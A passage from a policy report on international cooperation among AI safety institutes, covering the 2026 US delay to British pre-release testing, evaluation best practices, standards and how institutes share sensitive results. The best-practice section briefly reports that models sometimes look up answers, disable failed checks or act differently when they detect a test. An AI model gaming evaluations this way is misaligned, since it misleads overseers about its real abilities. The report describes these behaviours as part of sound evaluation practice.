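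The third commitment covers information-sharing and early warning. Governments and companies said they saw value in classifying incidents the same way, reporting serious ones promptly, and exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's criticism that the Declaration lacks teeth. The criticism is fair on enforcement, because the Declaration contains no penalty and no procedure for checking compliance. Its shutdown promise is more specific than most of the rest and covers unreleased models. However, the promise extends only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

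Nine national leaders signed, from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The table shows how the Network's members divided over the two documents.

| Network member | Call for Control, on the list of 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | – |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| European Union | Signed by the Commission president | – |
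| France | – | Signed |
| Japan | – | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | – |
| Republic of Korea | – | – |
| Singapore | Signed | – |
| United Kingdom | – | Signed |
| United States | – | – |

Canada is the only member on both lists, while the United States and Korea are on neither. A member's absence from a list is not necessarily a refusal, since some leaders may not have been invited to Paris. The pattern is still awkward for a coordinator because eight of the ten members have endorsed some form of common testing standards, but in two different groups, and the United States, which has the leading developers, is in neither.

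France, Japan and Britain were not on the Call's September list, but they signed a Declaration that praises the Call's preparatory work. The Declaration omits the Call's most ambitious ideas, which were mandatory testing before release and a new international institution.

Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The signatures of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI show that American companies will sometimes join an international commitment without their government. This might encourage an orchestrator to bypass the US government and deal with developers directly, although less than two months earlier that government had shown how easily it could interrupt such dealings.

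### The American request and its reversal

American restrictions on foreign access began before September. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by imposing temporary export controls. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

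For a while the British institute seemed unaffected. That August, British minister Kanishka Narayan told Sandle of Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it formed around the original Mythos model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the British institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's account of that report, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute in this way. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that Washington alone would soon review frontier models.

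People could still see this as one company's choice. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the British government said it was still working closely with Anthropic. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly links these launches to what followed.

On 24 September Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported, in a story summarised by Stan, that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to go first "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the other stated aim as securing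 American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

The American official also claimed that the government had applied this policy to every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with the model. It is also unclear whether the policy explains the treatment of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access.

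The White House had made a request rather than issued an order, but the companies had good reason to take it seriously after the export controls in June. They did not object, according to Politico reporting cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kommersant also recalls President Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

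The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the reasons for the change are uncertain. Reuters saw a softer attitude to international work on AI safety and noted that Trump's AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was preparing to call for international regulation at the same time.

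The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1 because the institute had already missed the chance to test it before 1 September.

There is a reasonable security argument for testing at home first. A model that can break into computer networks would be dangerous if it leaked, and each additional organisation with early access makes a leak more likely. The United States also asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But if American agencies finish their review just before a release, British testers get no time with the model before it reaches the public. They can still test the public version afterwards, but they lose the chance to warn banks and hospitals in advance, and perhaps access to a version with weaker safeguards.

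Chatham House adds that tight control of valuable technology cannot fully stop its spread, and that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow development. Secrecy makes the American approach harder for allies to accept. According to Semafor, organisations on both the left and the right jointly asked the administration to publish its framework for AI security, which it had declined to do. Another government could rely on an American review only if it knew what the reviewers had tested and how.

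A different coordinator would have faced the same problem. If the OECD had been running the Network in September, the British institute would still have lost its early access, and the OECD would have had even less to offer Washington in return. A more neutral coordinator might reduce American suspicion a little, though. The Next Web suggests that a British-led network that relies on early access to American models could look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

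Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation in London, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start" and thought Britain could not base an AI strategy on its institute for more than two years. Brundage called the loss a worrying precedent. The October reversal is only weak evidence against McBride's prediction, because the White House could make the same request again.

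The United States still pursues international cooperation on AI through Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative it leads. Nearly three dozen countries have signed the initiative's declaration on AI regulatory policy, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*. But the American institute stayed out of the Network's third joint testing exercise. A coordinator therefore has to persuade Washington that the Network offers something unavailable through arrangements the United States controls.

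### China and wider membership

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but has never belonged to the Network, so the Network lacks the government with the most influence over some of the strongest developers outside the United States. Members can still test Chinese models, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and many leading Chinese models are free to download. But tests of published models happen after release and reveal little about how a company trained its model or what stronger systems it has not released.

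The case against full Chinese membership is also substantial. A good test of hacking ability contains working knowledge of how to attack networks, and a good biological test may contain more dangerous knowledge. The United States would probably share less if China were a full member. It might also leave, in which case the Network would have gained one major AI power but lost another.

Direct talks between the two governments are an alternative. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike cooperation between institutes, that agreement needs no common test methods. Relations over AI do not seem to have eased since then, judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

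Tiered membership might allow limited contact without full membership. It could work as follows:

- Full members would help to design tests, take part in joint exercises and discuss sensitive results.
- Associates would use the Network's methods and join exercises on models that are already public.
- Observers would attend open technical sessions and comment on drafts, but would not see dangerous test material.

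Chinese researchers could begin as observers, on subjects such as how to report uncertainty in a score. Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone would be natural associates, since they signed the Paris Declaration but are not in the Network. Finland and the Netherlands are already represented indirectly through the EU. Wider membership would also help meet the Call's request that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.

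Informal tiers already exist. NIST (2025) reported in September that the American and British institutes had worked together to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that the companies had made improvements as a result. The other eight members did not take part. Formal tiers would at least make such differences visible and give smaller members a known way to move up.

Membership tiers could also make present inequalities permanent. If the Network based full membership on testing capacity, members such as Kenya might drop to a lower tier, although the mission statement commits the Network to including countries at all levels of development. It would be fairer to give the ten members an equal say in setting the agenda and use tiers only for access to sensitive material. Even then, formal rank would not guarantee access, as Britain discovered while coordinating the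 Network.

### A body with binding powers

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 episode by arguing that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. An international body could extend that rule across borders. A treaty might require developers to notify this body before releasing a model above a certain level of capability. The body would then order tests by approved institutes, and member governments would block the release if the model failed.

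Binding rules would reduce the temptation to test lightly if members punished countries that cut corners. Voluntary coordination handles this temptation badly. Binding rules would also protect countries that have no developers and therefore little influence over how carefully companies test.

The political obstacles are formidable. The United States and China would both have to join a treaty, because most leading developers are based there. Neither signed the Call, which asks only that a new institution be explored. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, although Reuters thought his position might be shifting. Even governments that favour international regulation may be unwilling to let a foreign body delay one of their own companies' products.

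The technical argument for waiting is that models overtake tests quickly, so a treaty that fixed today's methods would soon be useless or give false reassurance. This is a good argument against putting test methods into a treaty, but a weaker one against a duty to submit models for testing. Governments could write the duty into law and let a technical committee revise the methods every few months. They would still need enough skilled testers, and a new organisation would probably recruit many of them from the institutes it was meant to work with.

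National laws are a more realistic route to compulsory testing. Britain, Canada or Japan could require tests as a condition of sale, and their institutes could use methods the Network had agreed on. Narayan told Sandle in August that the government would consider regulation if it seemed likely to help. If several large markets adopted similar rules, developers would have a strong commercial reason to comply, even without a treaty.

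However, a rule tied to sales cannot cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only to customers in its home country. Anthropic, for example, initially restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. Only the United States could require testing of models like that.

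## Agreeing on common test methods

A government that made testing compulsory would have to define an adequate test, and would probably look for a method that specialists had already agreed on. Such methods usually start in meetings and go through several stages before becoming law, if they ever do. The table shows these stages for the practice of recording the prompts, tools and settings used to elicit a model's abilities.

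| Stage | Progress with elicitation records | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Network members met researchers and companies in San Diego, December 2025 | The institutes that take part | An institute stays away or keeps its experience to itself |
| Published consensus | Members agreed that reports should describe elicitation, February 2026 | The ten members | Disagreement, which leaves the point as an open question |
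| Detailed guidance | Members listed the settings to record, July 2026 | The members write it; evaluators choose whether to follow it | Too few staff, or evaluators who ignore it |
| Formal standard | An international specification on testing, which covers documentation, is in draft | National standards bodies, by vote | Enough votes against, or years of delay |
| Law or contract | The EU's code of practice requires reproducible evaluations | Legislators, regulators and buyers | Political opposition, or a method that has gone out of date |

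The stages can come in a different order. The EU published its code in July 2025, five months before the San Diego meeting.

### Eight points of agreement

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the members agreed on after San Diego:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
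- The settings should suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Even evaluators with little money should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- A report should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and tests should take account of real-world conditions.
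- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, so the members agreed on it fairly easily. They left five harder questions open: whether an evaluation needs a "risk model" (an explanation of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm), what evaluators should do first when resources are short, how much they should publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test whole AI systems.

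The papers that Singapore, France and Canada published in July addressed three of these questions. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute advised evaluators to ask what decision a result would inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. None of the three papers covered risk models or report templates. Without a common template, a reader has to search every report for the same few settings, and may find that some are missing.

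The American account of the February agreement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), has a different emphasis. It calls the consensus "preliminary" and links it to work already under way at the American institute, which had released a draft guide to automated testing, NIST AI 800-2, two weeks earlier. NIST also promised to keep advocating American interests in the Network. This is a fairly open statement of why a government might want to write the first draft, which other members usually find easier to amend than to replace.

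### Inside the best practice document

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators, particularly new ones, who use tests that other people have built. It covers evaluations in which software grades the answers, often with the help of a second AI model.

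An evaluator should first state the purpose of the test and define the ability it measures, such as answering graduate-level science questions, then survey the public tests and reject unsuitable ones. A test is no longer useful for comparing leading models if they all score near the top. Results can be too high if a model saw the questions during training. Automated grading can tempt evaluators to measure whatever software can easily mark, so the members recommend checking a sample of the automated grades against human judgements.

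To make results comparable, the document recommends always scoring every model the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Evaluators may have to use different prompts to find out what each model can do at its best, but they should keep the prompt fixed if they want to compare how models respond to it.

Elicitation carries its own risk, because an evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best result may have found one that happens to suit those questions. To prevent this, the members suggest dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, for example, an evaluator could use 4 for initial experiments, 150 for improving the prompts and settings, and 46 for the final result. Nobody should look at the last set until the tuning is finished.

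This protection makes the final score less precise. If a model answers half of the 46 final questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 points if all 200 questions were used. The members note that their percentages (70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result) are only a rule of thumb, and that the number of questions in each set usually matters more. Someone with a small test therefore has to accept a biased score, accept an imprecise one, or write more questions.

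Evaluators should keep full logs of what the model received and produced, along with the exact version of the model, the test code and the settings. They should also record which company hosted the model, because hosts sometimes run the same model in a cheaper form that performs worse. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal this problem.

Logs also help evaluators check whether a score is genuine. Models sometimes search the internet for the answers or disable a check they have failed. They may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which they do not always mention. The members recommend reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and using AI scanners when there are too many to read. People should also check a sample of the scanners' findings.

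These instructions are useful, but almost all of them use the word "should", and few include a minimum. One evaluator could run each question twice and another fifty times, and both would be following the guidance if they recorded and justified their choice, which would at least let readers see the difference.

### What it adds to the American guidance

NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is written for a wider audience, mainly technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, including developers and businesses that use it. Its three parts cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document refers readers to this draft about ten times and mainly adds advice for independent evaluators and more detail on elicitation.

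The Network's document also does not cover how to interpret results, although several of the February principles were about how to report them. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, as well as uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also largely excludes tests of AI agents, though the members think that many of the same practices apply. That omission is serious for a network concerned with the most advanced models. For example, the British institute tested Mythos Preview as an agent on a simulated company network.

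Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises the American draft for concentrating on accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. If one always fails at the same tasks, users can avoid giving it those, but if the other fails at different tasks each time, they cannot rely on it for any of them. The researchers ran more than 500 tests on 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They ran each task five times and wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The Network's document also recommends repeated trials but lets evaluators set the number according to their budget.

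The American institute has since moved on to uplift studies, another subject that the Network left aside. It released a draft on 24 November 2026, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. If the Network takes up uplift studies, it will probably start from an American text again.

### From guidance to a formal standard

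A government institute can publish guidelines on its own authority, but a formal standard, as NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) explains, needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body. For AI, the main body is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies hold the votes there, so the safety institutes can supply drafts and experts but cannot decide the outcome.

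Singapore provides the clearest example of guidance taking this route. Its government wrote a "Starter Kit" for testing applications built on language models, which the Network's best practice document cites. Singapore's proposal for an international specification, ISO/IEC 42119-8, builds on the kit, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). But Singapore did not wait for the Network. The project began in September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the entry from the German standards body DIN, and ISO now reports that a working group has prepared a draft.

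SC 42 is much larger than the Network. Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts at the committee's meeting in April 2026, including a delegation from China. China therefore has a say in formal testing standards even though it does not belong to the Network. Wider participation makes a standard more credible abroad, but it also gives more countries a chance to block it. At the main vote on a full international standard, ISO requires approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members and allows no more than a quarter of all votes to be negative. If 40 participating members voted, 11 could stop a draft that the other 29 supported. Singapore has proposed a technical specification, a lighter document that ISO uses for subjects still under development.

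NIST has tried to shorten the process with "zero drafts", nearly complete texts that it writes after public consultation and then offers to standards bodies. Its draft on testing will go to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. NIST warns that standards bodies will probably change the drafts, and says the testing draft will provide a general framework instead of specific test methods. The project began in March 2025, but at the end of July 2026 the text on testing was still an outline.

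### How voluntary standards gain force

Contracts are the simplest way to make a standard binding, because a buyer can require it without a new law. NIST has announced that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has an agreement with the American institute to support AI evaluation during procurement. A government that bought only models tested by an agreed method would give developers a commercial reason to use that method. This works best where the government is a large customer.

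European law gives standards a more formal role. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the European standards organisations to write standards that support the law. Once the Commission approves such a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence against this. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets those requirements. Few companies want that extra work, so a voluntary standard can become the normal way to comply.

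European committees can also adopt international texts. They are doing so with an ISO/IEC standard on the quality of AI systems, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*. A method that succeeded in SC 42 could enter European law this way, but only if it met the Act's requirements, which concern protecting health, safety and fundamental rights as well as measuring performance.

Until a suitable European standard exists, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. The code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result also holds outside the test) and reproducibility. These terms are broad, so the July document, which the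 EU AI Office agreed to as a member of the Network, could help the office decide what they mean in practice.

World trade law provides another route. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, countries that regulate products must use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru used this provision and a voluntary international food standard to win a case against the EU's rules on which fish could be sold as sardines.

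The Network could not easily produce a standard with this status. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to all WTO members. The organisation behind the dolphin standard did not qualify, because new countries could join only by invitation. The ten-member Network would probably fail for the same reason, whereas ISO would have a much better claim. In addition, the agreement applies to goods, so it may not cover AI models that companies sell as online services.

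### Bank capital rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision shows that agreed methods can spread widely without legal authority. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, and its decisions are not binding. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full and required $8 million of capital, while the same amount in home mortgages counted for half and required $4 million. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard.

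Technical merit only partly explains why countries joined the Basel capital agreement. In 1987 the American and British authorities had agreed on a common capital standard, and the prospect that they would apply it to foreign banks helped persuade Japan and others to join a wider agreement. The Basel Committee's members could also write the rules into domestic regulation. Of the Network's ten members, only the EU AI Office has comparable powers.

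In 2012 the committee began to review whether members' rules matched the agreed text, and it found that some did not fully match. Its 2014 review graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, partly because European rules exempted many derivatives from a capital charge and reduced the capital needed for loans to small businesses. The United States received a better grade, "largely compliant". The reviews led several countries, including Brazil and Switzerland, to amend their rules while the reviewers were still at work, but the EU kept its main exemptions for years after its review.

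Even national rules that matched the agreed standard did not guarantee consistent results. For a study published in 2013, the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans using their own models, as the rules allowed. The differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points, though most banks were within 1 point of the benchmark. A reader who saw only the published ratios could not have told whether a bank with a higher ratio was safer or had made more optimistic assumptions.

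AI evaluators could easily repeat this experience, since two institutes that both follow the July document could still reach different conclusions about the same model. To detect this, the institutes would have to test the same model and compare their logs as well as their scores, because checking that each had adopted the document would not reveal the problem.

The Basel record therefore supports common methods, with two reservations. First, widespread adoption depended on national regulators and access to markets, neither of which the Network controls. Second, the committee discovered the differences between banks only because it looked for them, and the Network has no equivalent programme for reviewing how its members apply the guidance.

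### Slow standards and fast models

An ISO planning guide allows up to two years for a standard on the accelerated track and three years on the default one. The Network took about seven months after its San Diego meeting to produce its best practice document, helped by a small membership and an existing American draft. Even that is slow compared with AI progress. The British institute's expert-level hacking challenges went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year. If a committee had chosen them for a formal standard in 2025, they might have been nearly useless by the time the standard was published.

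Delay also matters less for some parts of a test than for others. NIST has ranked possible subjects for AI standards by readiness. It considers terminology and evaluation methods urgent and ready, but thinks test datasets need more scientific work first. This suggests that formal standards could cover definitions, records, the separation of tuning questions from final ones, and the reporting of uncertainty, which should all still make sense after the models change. The Network could keep the tasks, and advice on computing budgets, in guidance that it revises every few months.

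More documents will not necessarily help evaluators. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow. The Network could reduce the confusion by maintaining one short, dated guide and withdrawing old advice. It has not set a date for revising the July document, so a contract that cites the document today could still require the 2026 version long after evaluators have stopped using it.

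## Sharing information

Common test methods are of limited use if institutes keep their results to themselves. The Network's members promised in 2024 to share results "as appropriate", which left each institute to decide what was appropriate. This is often a hard decision, because the details that would help a foreign institute most could also help a criminal, a rival company or a hostile government.

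### Eight kinds of information

The table is a rough guide to the information institutes hold or might receive. The entries for value and danger are general judgements, and a single test report can contain several kinds of information.

| Information | Usual owner | Main legal restraint | Value to other institutes | Danger if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | The institute that wrote them | Copyright | High | Low, unless they explain how to bring out dangerous abilities |
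| Test software | The institute or outside programmers | Software licence | High; saves months of work | Low |
| Results on released models | The institute that ran the test | Few, unless the developer gave special access | High | Usually low |
| Results on unreleased models | The institute, subject to the developer's terms | Confidentiality agreement, trade secrets law | Very high; allows time to prepare | High |
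| Hazardous test questions | The institute or a contractor | Official secrecy laws, export controls | High for institutes with secure facilities | Very high |
| Ways past safeguards | The tester who found them | Access agreement with the developer | High until the developer fixes the weakness | High |
| Company secrets | The developer | Trade secrets law, contract | Low for most tests | Very high |
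| Incident reports | The company or agency that wrote them | Confidentiality and data protection laws | High and urgent | Depends on the detail |

Contracts probably restrict what institutes share more than any of the laws do. Nine of the ten members depend on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models, and a developer can make confidentiality a condition of access. An institute that sent test results abroad without permission might not receive the next model. The simplest solution is to ask the developer, before testing starts, for permission to send a short summary to named partners.

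In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, unless another law authorises it. British officials can face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act for damaging disclosures about defence, security or international relations. Export controls in many countries cover technical information about weapons, so emailing a set of biological test questions abroad may require a licence.

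The EU's AI Act requires the AI Office to protect developers' confidential information. The Act also allows the European Commission to exchange this information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Most of the Network's members are not regulators, so it is unclear whether this provision covers them.

Freedom of information laws can force an institute to publish information it has received from another institute. Many of these laws exempt information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, but the sender still has to trust the recipient's officials and courts to apply the exemption.

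### What Britain and the United States might share

The British and American institutes know more than the others because they have worked most closely with leading developers. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that they decide what to pass on to the whole Network by checking whether a useful piece of information includes anything that may belong to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

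If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. When they are unsure, they should decide case by case. Thurnherr applies the test as follows:

- **Share by default:** lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, test software, and definitions of an AI incident.
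- **Decide case by case:** early safety research, forecasts of AI capabilities, detailed evaluation methods, and test results on models that are already public.
- **Withhold by default:** test results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, companies' technical secrets, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on leading developers.

Countries have partly selfish reasons to share information. If other countries' institutes adopt similar expectations, British and American companies face fewer conflicting demands, and developers have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Foreign institutes can also take on some of the research. But companies may stop cooperating if their secrets spread, and a leaked result can point a rival or criminal towards a dangerous ability they had not thought to try.

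Thurnherr adds that institutes can share too much even when nothing leaks. If they all use the same methods, they may all miss the same problem. Two institutes can reduce this risk by testing a model separately before they compare notes.

The framework is a sensible starting point, but it gives too little weight to benefits. If the answer to either question is yes, the information is withheld by default, however useful it would be. Suppose an institute discovers, two weeks before a model's release, that the model can break into a program many hospitals use. Other countries could use those two weeks to protect their hospitals, but by default they wouldn't get the result until after the release.

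A warning that named the hospital program, but not the model or the method of attack, would provide most of the benefit at much less risk. Thurnherr allows for this kind of compromise with cyber incidents, where institutes might share a less detailed report, and it would work for test results too.

### Canada's case for openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) covers what evaluators should tell the public as well as each other, and recommends as much transparency as possible by default. Its minimum requirements largely match the principles the Network's members had agreed on in February, but it adds that evaluators should disclose any conflict of interest.

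The addition matters for governments as well as private evaluators. Canada's institute has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian AI developer Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Under its own rule, the institute should mention the memorandum whenever it publishes results on a Cohere model.

The Canadian post also shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions is likely between 74% and 89% (a 95% confidence interval). A rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better, but readers can't tell this from the two percentages without knowing the number of questions.

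Evaluators should still withhold some material, in the Canadian institute's view:

- **Hazardous questions and answers.** Evaluators can instead describe how they wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples.
- **Ways past a model's safeguards.** Public reports should leave out anything that would help a reader repeat the attack.
- **Test questions that developers might train on.** Training on them would inflate a model's score.

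Evaluators withhold ordinary test questions mainly to keep results accurate, rather than because the questions are dangerous. A developer can train a model on published questions, or use a sample of them to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The Canadian institute therefore thinks that evaluators can substantially reduce the problem only by withholding a large proportion of the questions. Outsiders cannot fully check a test that is mostly secret, but another institute with access to the whole set could check it for them. This is a good reason for institutes to share some material that they should not publish.

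The Canadian post therefore distinguishes three audiences. The public should receive enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, can receive more sensitive details under suitable controls. Developers may need everything, including the exact weakness, so they can fix it.

Canada's institute seems to trust the Network more than Thurnherr does. It lists the Network's members among the bodies that could receive results showing how to bypass safeguards, whereas Thurnherr leaves the sharing of such detailed methods to case-by-case decisions. The post recommends "careful vetting" before anyone shares hazardous datasets, but does not explain how to do it. A sender needs some way to judge how secure each recipient is and how many recipients it can safely share with.

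### How large should the circle be?

Suppose that each institute receiving a secret file has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If a member shares the file with its nine partners in the Network, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. With only three partners, it is about 6%. The next table repeats the calculation for more careful and less careful partners.

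| Chance that each partner leaks | At least one leak among three partners | At least one leak among nine partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 5% | 14% | 37% |

If each partner independently has a 2% chance of leaking the information, moving from three partners to nine raises the risk of a leak by almost 11 percentage points. If a leak would cause $1 billion of damage, the six extra partners would have to bring benefits worth more than about $107 million to justify the added risk.

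The benefit of warning more countries about a weakness in common software could easily outweigh the risk of a leak. Each additional country can protect its own banks and hospitals, and a leak does less damage once most users have installed a fix. The risk is probably too great for sharing test questions about biological weapons as widely. After three institutes have run the test, a fourth would add little confidence in the result, and nobody can undo the leak of a dangerous recipe.

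Some institutes are more careful than others. If a sender added one partner with a 10% chance of leaking to three partners with a 2% chance each, the overall risk of a leak would rise from 6% to 15%, nearly as much as if it had added six more partners with a 2% chance each. Leaks also may not be independent, since several institutes could store files on the same insecure system. Both problems make security checks valuable. If better checks cut each partner's risk from 2% to 1%, the risk from sharing with all nine partners would fall by almost half.

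### What the UK-Canada partnership adds

Four countries with institutes in the Network, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, already belong to Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance whose fifth member, New Zealand, has no institute in the Network. In October 2026 Britain and Canada decided to use the alliance for AI.

The UK and Canada agreed in May 2024 to work together on AI safety. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, they would share expertise and computing power and make it easier for staff to work in each other's institutes. In July 2025 the institutes signed a $1 million partnership to fund research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

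The renewed agreement, which the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced on 13 October, goes further in several ways:

- The governments will improve their arrangements for sharing information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".
- They will hold regular exchanges on the capabilities of advanced models, emerging risks and evaluation methods.
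- They will work on compatible security standards, so that each country can recognise practices the other has approved.
- They will explore coordinated evaluations.

The Five Eyes channels are the most useful addition. They come with secure communications, security-cleared staff, and long experience of handling secrets. Intelligence partners also usually ask the original source before passing information on. Building all this from scratch for ten countries would take years.

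The 2026 announcement is weaker on staff exchanges than the 2024 one. In 2024 the governments said they would put measures in place to support exchanges, but in 2026 they promised only to explore them. The 2026 announcement also doesn't list information that the institutes must share or set any deadlines.

The partnership also cannot override a contract with a developer. Britain might have worrying results on an unreleased American model but lack permission to share them with Canada. The American request in September to delay British testing showed that Britain might also have no results to share. Canada can offer some access of its own through Cohere, but most leading developers are in the United States.

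Expanding such arrangements could also divide the Network. The EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea and Singapore are outside Five Eyes, so they would not see reports sent through its channels. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported in 2024 that Britain and the United States already had their own agreement to share information and develop evaluations together. If all important findings moved through these smaller groups, the full Network would have little to discuss except methods. Members of the smaller groups could limit the damage by sending the rest of the Network a short, less sensitive version of each important warning.

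### The securities regulators' memorandum

Stock market regulators have built a much larger group for sharing sensitive information. They needed one because a trader can commit fraud in New York through a bank account in a country where American investigators have no powers. In the 1980s and 1990s, regulators tried to solve this problem with agreements between pairs of countries. In some of the early agreements, they acknowledged that neither side had the legal authority to share information.

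After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted to stop terrorist financing, which gave regulators political support for a broader arrangement. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) created its Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding. The memorandum is not legally binding, but a regulator must pass a rigorous assessment before signing it.

IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions* explains how a regulator joins. An applicant answers nine questions about its powers and sends copies of the relevant laws. It must show, for example, that it can obtain bank records, that secrecy laws will not prevent it from sharing them, and that it can protect confidential information it receives from abroad. A team of foreign regulators checks the answers and reports to a larger screening group. The chairs of three IOSCO committees make the final decision. Regulators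 without the necessary powers can join a separate list if they commit to seeking them.

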